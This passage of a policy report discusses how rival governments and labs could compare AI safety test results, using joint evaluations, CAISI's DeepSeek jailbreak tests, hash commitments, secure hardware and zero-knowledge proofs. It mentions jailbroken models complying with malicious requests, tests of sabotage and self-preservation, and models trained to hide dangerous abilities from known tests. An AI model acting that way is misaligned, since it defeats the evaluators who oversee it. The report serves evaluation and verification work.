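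The puzzles also contained faults. One gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A more capable model might have worked around most of these faults. If two countries adopted the same faulty puzzle, they could both get the same wrong score.

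The exercise of 2026 comes closest to the situation of two rivals with a common standard. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe how Singapore and South Korea agreed on 12 scenarios, three models, a judge model and the marking criteria, then built their testing software separately. In one scenario, an agent has to send the notes of a meeting to an outside company without revealing that its employer may sue that company. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each model. The table shows how often the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing:

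| Model | Singapore's six scenarios, run by Singapore | The same, run by Korea | Korea's six scenarios, run by Singapore | The same, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap is 23 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred such comparisons. The institutes differed there over how often Model B completed the task correctly. They nearly agreed on safety, as Singapore found that the model leaked nothing in any of its 60 runs and Korea found the same in 59 of 60.

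On this combined measure, both institutes also ranked the models in the same order for each set of scenarios. Rankings may therefore be easier to reproduce than scores, though Model B's lead over Model A on Singapore's scenarios was twice as large in Singapore's runs as in Korea's. The order did change on a narrower measure, the share of correctness criteria met in the Korean scenarios. Singapore ranked Model B first on it, while Korea ranked Model A first.

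Part of the remaining difference comes from how Singapore treated unfinished runs. It left out 17 of its 180 runs of the Korean scenarios because they reached a limit before finishing. If it had counted them as failures, its three figures would have been 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, each within two points of Korea's.

Other differences are harder to remove. Each institute used a language model to play the customer or employee, and in some runs this simulated user made things up. One invented a flight confirmation after the agent said it could not find the booking. A tester who did not read the transcripts would blame the agent for what followed.

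The marking went better than in 2025, probably because the criteria were narrow questions of fact, such as whether an email disclosed a particular kind of password. People who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Most of the remaining disputes were about interpretation. In one run, an agent was supposed to remove secrets from a set of reports but read only their titles. The judge marked it as safe because it had leaked nothing, while the human marker said the run had not tested how the agent handled secrets.

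### Two companies test each other

In August 2025, competitors OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the simulated scenarios covered misuse, flattery of the user, sabotage and self-preservation. No model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

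According to VentureBeat, both companies agreed that models trained to reason, including o3, o4-mini and Claude 4, resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. Yet o4-mini appears among the weaker models for misuse in simulated scenarios. The two findings are compatible, since a model may resist a jailbreak and still comply with a harmful request that fits the scenario. But if two rivals each published a single "safety score" for o4-mini, the scores could easily contradict each other without either rival having made a mistake.

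The exercise shows that commercial rivals can let each other look for faults in their models and publish what they find. It is weaker evidence on whether testers agree, because each company used its own tests. Repeating the exercise with both companies running the same test on all the models would be more informative.

### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese models whose weights are public. In September 2025, NIST announced that models from DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

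CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In one widely reported result, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the same DeepSeek model was also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task.

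An earlier test by other researchers had a similar result. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1 and all of them worked, compared with 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview. The two studies used different prompts and model versions, so their numbers should not match exactly, and 50 successes out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 94%. Both studies found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak, but the American figure was 8% in the later study and 26% in the earlier one.

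How CAISI ran the models may explain part of the gap. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own computers instead of using the developers' online services. That is possible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss but not normally for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are secret. If CAISI used the companies' services for those two, extra filters there might have blocked some of the malicious requests, while DeepSeek's models ran without such filters. The comparison with gpt-oss, which anyone can download, is the fairest of the four.

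In its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a set of difficult science questions. CAISI says it did this to rule out mistakes in running the model. It also compared its results with those in DeepSeek's technical report. A Chinese reader can check both steps, which makes the remaining differences harder to dismiss as sabotage or incompetence.

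Developers also adjust tests. The Chinese company Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it removed some of a programming benchmark's checks against cheating because they rejected valid solutions, and had a language model inspect the solutions instead. This may well be an improvement, but an American tester who kept the original checks would probably get a lower score. Because Z.ai disclosed the change, the tester could at least find the reason for the difference.

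Presentation also affects whether a rival will accept a result. NIST's announcement quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". His remark does not make CAISI's measurements less accurate, but a Chinese official has little reason to trust a tester when the secretary who oversees it treats the test as a contest.

### When the testers agree on the words but not the harm

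Most of the differences so far concern measurement, and better instructions would reduce them. Others would remain even if measurement were perfect, because the testers have different laws or values. The multilingual tests included a request for copyrighted text, T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Vij and colleagues note that copyright in the poem expired in Canada in 2016, so a Canadian marker had no reason to want the model to refuse. French and English markers judged similar replies about disabling copyright protection differently, because only the French marker thought the details were specific enough to act on. The agent tests raised the question of whether an assistant may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

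The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same point about more serious dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that the same output may carry little risk in one setting and be dangerous in another.

The United States and China disagree most sharply over political content. By CAISI's count, DeepSeek's models gave "inaccurate and misleading" answers to politically sensitive questions four times as often as the American models did. CAISI also reported that answers from the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, and 7% when they were in English. It warned that these scores were not comparable with those in its first DeepSeek report, because it had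 since expanded the set of questions.

A Chinese laboratory could run the same questions, get the same 26% and consider it too low. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a reply that CAISI counts as censorship may be one that a Chinese regulator requires. Better testing methods will not settle that disagreement. The two sides could still agree on the count if testers recorded only whether a reply contained a particular statement and each government decided for itself whether it should.

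Separating the two kinds of disagreement matters most for subjects on which the countries largely agree. If a single safety score combines results on political questions with results on bomb-making help, each government can reject the whole score because of the politics. Separate scores would let them compare results on weapons, fraud and hacking without discussing Taiwan.

### A fair trial between rivals

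An American and a Chinese institute would need fairly few resources to find out how well their test results agree. They would need at least one open model from each country, so that neither tests only its rival's product. Each would download the weights and compute a short code from the files, and matching codes would show that both had the same model. They could also test a copy of each model with weakened safeguards. If a test gave similar results for the copy and the original, agreement between the institutes on that test would mean little.

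Before starting, the two institutes would write down the prompts, languages, temperature, length limits, number of runs and how to count unfinished runs. Each would reproduce a published score, as CAISI did, to show that its equipment worked. Each would also run the whole test twice, because the two institutes' results cannot be expected to match more closely than one institute's repeated results do.

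They would then exchange results at the same time, so that neither could adjust its figures to match or embarrass the other. They would compare code and transcripts only after the exchange, to find the causes of any gap, and would publish the scores from before and after the corrections. The institutes that tested Llama found their errors by sharing code and logs. Rivals could do the same without exposing secrets, as long as the models and tasks were already public and they had written the testing software for this purpose.

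Finally, each side would mark the other's transcripts as well as its own, without knowing which institute had produced them or what verdict the other had given. Suppose these are the shares of replies marked as harmful:

| | American markers | Chinese markers |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the American run | 20% | 14% |
| Replies from the Chinese run | 24% | 18% |

The American markers are stricter by six points, and the Chinese run produced more harmful replies by four points. If each institute published only its own marking of its own run, these differences would largely cancel out, and the results would look close, at 20% for the American institute and 18% for the Chinese one. The engineers could look for the cause of the four-point difference in their software and settings. The people who wrote the marking rules could read the disputed replies to see whether the six-point difference came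 from vague rules or from the two countries disagreeing about what is harmful.

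## How results can be compared without revealing sensitive uses

American and Chinese institutes can test the same open model because anyone can download it. But no navy will publish the software that steers its patrol boats, or reveal the boats' routes or radar range. Two navies could still compare the results of audits that keep these details secret. Bucknall and colleagues rated compliance checks among the less risky work for rivals to share, and they include audits whose reported results outsiders can check. They add that such audits could also make a government's claims about its own AI easier to believe.

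The table lists six designs from the least to the most technical. Two navies could combine several of them.

| Design | What the rival learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the process | Test plans, measures and report formats | The system and every result |
| Use a substitute task | A score on a harmless task of similar difficulty | The real task and the score on it |
| Report a pass or a range | Roughly how well the system did | The exact score and the failures |
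| Commit to a result | A string of characters now, the result later | The result until then, and the system |
| Test in protected hardware or at a third party | The result | The system from the tester, and the test from the developer |
| Give a zero-knowledge proof | That a particular hidden model reached a score | The model, and the exact score if the parties wish |

### Publishing the process

Each navy could publish its test plan, its measures and a blank copy of its report form. The other navy's engineers might notice that the plan includes no encounters in fog and ask why, but they would learn nothing about how the boat performed. However, nobody outside a navy would know if it published a good plan and then ignored it.

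### Testing on a substitute task

A substitute task shares the technical difficulty of the secret task but has a different purpose. A boat that trails foreign warships has to hold a fixed distance from a moving vessel while avoiding other traffic. A boat that follows a survey ship into a busy harbour faces much the same problem, and a navy could publish its score on that task without mentioning warships. An army that searches satellite images for missile launchers could report how well its software finds logging lorries under trees.

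A navy could cheat by training its boat specifically to follow survey ships. Tests with the substitute ship can also mislead without any cheating, because a survey ship won't turn sharply to shake off a follower, as a warship might.

The navy can find out how good the substitute is by running ten versions of its software on both tasks and checking whether the versions that do well behind a survey ship also do well behind a warship. But it can't show its rival that comparison without revealing the secret task, so the rival has to judge from the engineering how similar the two tasks are.

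### Reporting a pass or a range

Each navy could test its own boat and report only whether it passed, or a range that contains its score, such as 95% to 99%. The two navies would have to fix the thresholds beforehand, because a rival that can ask about any threshold can work out the score. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range in which the score lies, so seven answers can narrow it from 100 percentage points to less than one.

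A navy can cheat simply by reporting false results, and the best defence is to watch its boats at sea. Suppose a navy reports that its boats break the collision rules in at most 0.1% of encounters, and its rival then records three breaches in 100 encounters at sea. If the boats performed as well at sea as reported, the chance of three or more breaches would be less than one in 6,000. Either the report is false or encounters at sea are harder than those in the test, and the rival has good reason to ask which.

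The need to compare results without revealing sensitive uses favours tests of behaviour that outsiders can observe. From a distance, a rival can count how often a boat breaches the collision rules, but not how often it misreads its sonar.

### Committing to a result

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Two institutes could compare hashes to confirm that they had downloaded the same model. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash, so a navy can record its result in a file, publish the hash and reveal the file months later. Anyone can then hash the file to confirm that the navy did not change it. If both navies publish their hashes before either reveals its file, neither can wait for the other's figure and then report a slightly better one.

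The file must also contain a long random number. A test with 3,000 encounters has only 3,001 possible breach totals. Without the random number, a rival could hash all of them in well under a second and see which one matched.

A hash prevents the navy from later changing its statement or the date, but the statement may still be false. A navy could also publish hashes of several results and reveal only the most flattering one, or refuse to reveal a bad one. A standard should therefore allow only one hash per test and count an unrevealed result as a failure.

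Each navy can also publish a hash of its software before anyone chooses the test encounters, so that neither can train its boat on them. To choose the encounters fairly, each navy picks a random number and publishes its hash. Both then reveal their numbers, and a program generates the encounters from the two combined. Each navy has to fix its number before seeing the other's, so neither can steer the choice. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) approves of a commercial scheme that follows a similar order. The developer commits to a model and the customer to a set of test questions. The customer then reveals the questions, and the developer must prove the accuracy it claimed or lose a deposit.

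A navy could also publish a single hash covering the records of all 3,000 encounters and let its rival choose 60 of them to inspect. If the navy had falsified 5% of the records, the rival would have a 95% chance of picking at least one. If it had falsified only three, turning breaches into successes, the chance would be about 6%. The rival can also check that a recorded track obeys the collision rules, but not that the boat's software produced it. And each track it sees may show how tightly the boat can turn.

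### Testing inside protected hardware

The rival cannot be confident that the software produced the result unless somebody other than the navy runs the test. A laboratory in a neutral country could do it. One navy would hand over its software, the other its encounters, and the laboratory would announce the result. Both navies would have to trust the laboratory's staff and its defences against the spies who would target it.

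Protected hardware replaces some of that trust. Certain processors can keep a program and its data encrypted while in use, so that even the machine's owner cannot read them, and can issue a signed statement of which program is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would hide a model from its tester and the test from the model's developer, and release only the result. It notes that a prototype of such an evaluation has already been built with current technology. Hiding the test matters because a developer that knows the questions could train its model to behave safely only on those questions, or to conceal a dangerous ability when given them.

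The two navies would first need a processor that both trust. A chipmaker or its government could build in a secret way to read the memory, so an American chip would do little to reassure a Chinese admiral. The test program could also leak secrets through its result, since a score with enough decimal places could encode part of the boat's software. The device should therefore release only a pass or a fail. Both sides should also read the program before it runs, but not the encounters it will load. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar precaution in the Open Skies Treaty, which let a country inspect a foreign observation aircraft before its flight or supply its own.

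A navy could also submit better software for testing than its boats carry. The device can compute a hash of the software it tested, but only inspecting a boat would show whether the same software is aboard.

### Proving a score in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without showing why. For the boat, it could show that the software with a certain hash passed a certain test, while keeping the software secret.

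*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how this works for a test score. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which serves the same purpose as a hash. The questions, the correct answers and the required score are public. The proof shows that the hidden weights match the commitment and that they produce the stated score on those questions. Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025), in *ZKP-FedEval*, also hid the score and proved only that a model's error was below a threshold. They used small networks that recognise handwritten digits or everyday physical activities.

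These proofs are practical because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If A and B each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, a sceptic can pick a random column of numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only three million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and C is wrong, the two sides match by chance with a probability of at most 1/p, which is tiny when p is large. Zero-knowledge proofs apply similar random checks to numbers that the developer has committed to but not revealed, and add random masks so that the checks reveal only whether the claimed result is correct.

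Making a proof takes much longer than checking it, though proving has become faster. *VeriLoRA* (2025) cites an early system that took 250 seconds to prove the accuracy of a decision tree, a simple kind of model, on 5,000 images. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *Sable* (2026) proves a run of about 4,000 tokens through a 64-layer language model in 92 seconds, after about 24 minutes of one-time preparation on each machine. But its developers have not yet built the zero-knowledge mode, so it proves that the calculation is correct but does not yet guarantee that the model stays hidden.

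If a language model of that size steered the boat, one machine would need just over three days to produce 3,000 proofs at 92 seconds each. But a boat may make 60 steering decisions in one encounter, and at one proof per decision the machine would need about six months. The proofs would also have to cover the simulator, because each turn changes what the boat meets next. A purpose-built controller would be far smaller than a language model, so proofs for it would probably become practical for a navy much sooner.

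Researchers have found ways to reduce the computation these checks require, with different tradeoffs. *Towards Verifiable AI* presents a method that lets a customer check a run in about 12 milliseconds but reveals some of the model's weights to the customer. Revealing weights may be acceptable for a commercial chatbot but not for a model used on a patrol boat. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies proofs to a version of DeepSeek-V3, a large open Chinese model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which deals with proofs about training, avoids repeating some work for each audit by having the developer commit to the finished weights once and reuse that commitment later.

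A proof can leak information through its size or the time it takes. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work by layer and keeps each partial proof under 4 kilobytes, however wide the layer is, so the size reveals little about the model's design. It timed complete layers only at small scale. *Sable* does the same amount of work whatever text the model processes.

If the proof system is sound, a navy can cheat only outside it, by choosing easy tests or by running different software at sea. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* points out that even a well-designed proof of accuracy gives no formal guarantee about data outside the audited set.

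### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner cannot let them learn how it works. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that would measure a warhead's radiation but show the inspector only a green or red light. As with protected hardware, each side had to worry that the other had tampered with the device.

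In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method of comparing warheads that never records the secret measurement. The inspector picks one warhead as a template, perhaps from a missile chosen at random, and compares other warheads with it. Neutrons pass through each object to an array of detectors. Beforehand, out of the inspector's sight, the owner preloads every detector with a count that complements the one the template should produce. If the template would let about 1,200 neutrons reach one detector, the owner preloads about 3,800, for a total of about 5,000. Other detectors start with different counts, but all finish near 5,000 if the object matches the template. A matching warhead therefore gives the inspector a uniform result that reveals nothing about the design, while a fake would produce visible differences.

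The owner could try to preload the detectors so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which one to use on the template and which on the other object. A set prepared for the fake will be used on the template half the time, exposing the fraud. After ten rounds, the owner has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the method in a laboratory, using patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads.

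Warhead inspection is only partly comparable to AI testing. Two warheads of the same type should be nearly identical, so the inspector only has to check that they match, but two navies' boats are supposed to differ, and a match would not show that either was safe. The warhead method is more relevant to confirming that a boat at sea carries the software that passed the test. Software is easier to compare than warheads, because a hash shows whether two copies are identical. But a crew can replace a boat's software in minutes once the inspector has left, and nobody can replace the core of a warhead that quickly.

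### Two navies in a public shipping lane

Two navies could combine the simpler designs as follows:

1. They choose a busy shipping lane where merchant ships broadcast their positions, and write a program that generates encounters from recorded traffic. The boat's task is to sail from one end to the other at a set speed. It passes if it breaks the collision rules in no more than three of 3,000 encounters.
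2. Each navy publishes a hash of its steering software.
3. They combine their random numbers to generate the 3,000 encounters.
4. Each navy runs the encounters on its own computers. By an agreed date, it publishes the hash of a file that contains the word "pass" or "fail" and a long random number.
5. Both navies reveal their files on the same day.
6. Over the next year, each counts the breaches that it sees the other's boats commit in the lane.

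The navies don't disclose their sensors, because the program gives the steering software the positions of other vessels directly, with the same errors for both navies. They don't mention their missions either, because the task is an ordinary voyage. If they distrust each other's reports, they can run the fourth step inside protected hardware or attach a zero-knowledge proof.

A boat that breaks the rules in 0.03% of such encounters would pass about 99% of the time. At 0.1% it would pass about 65% of the time, and at 0.3% only about 2%. If the report is honest, a rival that sees a pass can be 95% confident that the boat's true rate of rule-breaking is below about 0.26%.

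That conclusion applies only to steering in this lane, not to the radar, which may miss small wooden boats, or to secret missions. On a mission, the boat might sail at night, under jamming, without broadcasting its position, and with settings that let it break the collision rules. Suppose a tenth of its encounters happen on missions, and it breaks the rules in 5% of those and in 0.1% of the others. Its overall rate would be 0.59%, nearly six times its rate in the lane, and about 85% of its breaches would happen on missions. The rival could not infer any of this from the pass, or even whether the boat does better or worse on missions than in the lane.

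The result would still be useful, because the two countries' merchant ships use the lane every day and the rival would learn something about the boats its ships are most likely to meet.

### What still leaks

A navy's choice of tests reveals its priorities. If it asks for a test in sea ice, its rival will suspect that it has plans for the Arctic. If it refuses a test with radio jamming, the rival will wonder why. The navies could hide their interests by running every test on a standard public list, including those irrelevant to them, though this would waste some effort. A neutral body could also write the list, so that nobody learns which navy wanted which tests.

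Lists of failures are the hardest leak to avoid because they reveal weaknesses but are also the most useful results to share. A report that a boat often turns the wrong way when two small craft approach from behind at dusk would help other navies fix the same fault, but an enemy could use it to cause a collision. A navy could wait to disclose a failure until it has repaired every boat. Or two navies could send their lists to a third party, which would announce only the faults that appear on both. Neither navy would then expose a weakness that the other lacks, though another country could still exploit the announced faults.

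Dates can also reveal sensitive information. A new software hash shows that a navy has updated its boats, and a hurried retest after an exercise suggests that something went wrong. Retesting on a fixed schedule would hide most of this.

### What Washington keeps back

The United States has decided that even the content of some tests is too sensitive to publish. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers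 and researchers "as appropriate". Developers can volunteer covered models for early government access.

The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are secret, and that the White House has not published the framework, although it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A rival government therefore knows that the tests exist, that they concern hacking, and who makes the decision, which is less than it would learn from two navies that published only their test plans.

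Some of this secrecy is justified because a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect, as Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But she thinks the order goes too far, since approvals for drugs and vehicles involve published criteria or records that outsiders can eventually review. She expects very few foreign governments to trust an AI system because the NSA has certified it, and Chinese officials would have even less reason to do so.

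Other critics want outsiders to check the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The benchmark would stay secret, but the NSA would no longer be the only one judging it. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects generally favourable reactions from a Washington think tank, but one of their colleagues warns that government testers alone may not keep up with the number of new models.

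Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) is less critical of the benchmark. It argues that hacking is unusually easy to test, because a model either exploits a flaw or fails to, and that the main defect is that developers can decline to take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) questions whether developers can decline. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

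Secrecy now also covers results that used to be public. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations. The senator asked that CAISI keep publishing where possible and cited its work on DeepSeek's security flaws. CAISI's reports have been among the few official comparisons of American and Chinese models that Chinese readers could check.

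Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announces a lawsuit, filed on 1 September, seeking information about the framework's contents, the participating companies and its legal basis. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it is not known whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, joint tests, even with allies, could not include the most capable American models.

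The NSA could keep its benchmark secret and still make its decisions easier to check. Before it assesses any model, it could publish a hash of the tests, the threshold and a long random number, from which China would learn nothing about the tests. A judge or a congressional committee with security clearance could later use the hash to confirm that the agency had not moved the threshold to favour or punish a particular company.

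## What rivals have shared and agreed in practice

Supporters and opponents of sharing both cite the locks on nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union, and RAND notes that American officials withheld the locks from Pakistan. Both accounts are correct, and together they are the longest record of a nuclear power deciding whether to make another country's weapons safer.

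### Locks for nuclear weapons

Such a lock, formally called a permissive action link, is a coded switch in the circuit that arms a weapon. The weapon cannot detonate until someone enters the right code. Most later versions disable themselves after several wrong attempts. The United States developed the locks because it kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, in some cases loaded on allied aircraft with little more than an American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. President Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962.

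Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to put locks on its nuclear weapons too, because a missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one fired on Moscow's orders. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed the American locks in a public speech. The Americans explained the principle but kept their codes and warhead designs secret. In 2007, David Sanger and William Broad wrote in *The New York Times* that Washington had shared ideas about safeguards but not the technology.

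The United States was even more guarded with France, an ally. According to Sanger and Broad, American scientists in the 1970s listened to French scientists describe their warheads and told them only whether they were on the right track.

In the 1990s, the Clinton administration decided that giving China the locks used on American nuclear weapons was too risky, because they might improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. Designers had by then buried the locks deep inside the warhead, so it was hard to explain the locks without explaining the warhead. American and Chinese laboratories worked together for a few years on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, but that exchange collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American weapon designs.

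American officials considered sharing the locks with Pakistan after its nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 2001. Weapons scientists supported the idea, but the State Department held that the transfer would break American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan had doubts too, because an American lock might contain a hidden switch that let Washington disable the weapon. The United States instead spent nearly $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

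It is hard to tell whether such help strengthens the recipient. A lock adds nothing to a weapon's range, accuracy or explosive power. But a government that worries less about thieves and mutinous crews can spread its weapons over more bases and keep them closer to readiness, which is the seatbelt effect that RAND fears. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. Pakistan's has nearly tripled since 2007 without American locks, though Pakistani officials say they have developed their own codes. Both governments had other reasons to build more weapons, so we can infer little from these figures about the effect of the locks, and even less about whether either government took more risks with the weapons it had.

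A country may also have a lock and not really use it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, a Soviet visitor could have inspected the locks and been wrongly reassured.

### How AI differs from a locked bomb

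A lock doesn't change how well a bomb works, but reliability is part of an AI system's performance. When Müller and colleagues retrained their collision-avoidance controller to obey the rules more often, it reached its destination less often. Other changes could make a boat both safer and better at its missions. The United States did not share locks with China because it feared that safety technology would improve the weapon. That fear is stronger for AI training methods, which can improve performance, and weaker for a written test procedure, which can stay outside the system.

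The two technologies also fail differently. A lock stops people who disobey orders, and engineers can state in one sentence its main requirement that the weapon not detonate without the code. A patrol boat can cause a collision even when everyone aboard and ashore follows orders, and nobody has written down the correct response to every situation it may meet.

Governments own all nuclear weapons, so a president could decide to share the technology for locking them. But private companies build most frontier AI models, and some publish the weights for anyone to use. No two governments could ensure that everyone who downloaded an open model kept its safeguards in place.

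The locks became harder to share once designers built them into the warhead. AI safeguards could also become harder to share if they become more closely tied to each model's design.

### Official talks from 2023 to early 2026

China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at a British summit on AI safety. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm and agreed to study the risks together. At the same summit, a smaller group of governments and companies, which included the United States but not China, backed government testing of new models before release.

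Later that month, Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco and agreed to start official talks on AI, according to Fudan University. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

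The delegations differed in purpose as well as expertise. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, as it had with earlier climate talks, whereas the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Descriptions of the agenda also differ. Brookings says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, while Fudan University mentions AI risks and global governance.

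The Geneva talks produced no common standard and had no second round. The channel did not continue under the next American president, and Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement probably required little of them, because neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine. It did not specify how much an AI system could contribute to the warnings and advice a president receives beforehand, and it gave neither country a way to check the other's nuclear command system.

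Declarations on military AI have drawn in more countries, but support among the leading powers has weakened:

| Declaration | Countries in support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| American political declaration, issued in 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul blueprint for action, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
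| A Coruña principles, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 at the meeting | No | No |

Russia joined none of them. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea were also the only countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on military AI, which 159 countries supported.

The American declaration comes closest to a testing standard. It calls on armed forces to give each AI system explicit, well-defined uses and to test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life. That is a fair summary of verification and validation, but the declaration sets no test cases or failure rates, and each country judges its own compliance. The A Coruña principles also called for risk assessments and robust testing. At that meeting, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to accept tighter ones than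 their adversaries.

### A standards committee that kept working

Engineers from rival nations have cooperated more than their diplomats have. ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, have a joint committee on AI, SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American standards institute provides the secretariat, and the first chairman, Wael William Diab, then worked for the Chinese company Huawei. Americans, Chinese and Russians have all taken part.

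The committee's members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. A draft international standard generally passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. No country can therefore impose or block a text alone, though one that sends many experts can influence the drafting.

Besides the two documents on explanation, the committee has produced a specification for measuring how well classifiers perform (ISO/IEC TS 4213) and a standard on using formal methods to assess whether neural networks are robust (ISO/IEC 24029-2). An American and a Chinese laboratory could use these to agree on what an error rate means before either tested anything. Experts did not have to exchange models or say what their governments used AI for to write them.

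SC 42 is the best evidence that rivals can share methods without sharing systems. It kept working through a trade war, export controls on chips and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. However, its standards are voluntary and mostly leave users to choose their own acceptable failure rates. They were written for general use, so they don't cover matters such as jamming or the laws of war. Nobody has compared similar systems built with and without them, so it is unclear whether common methods reduce accidents.

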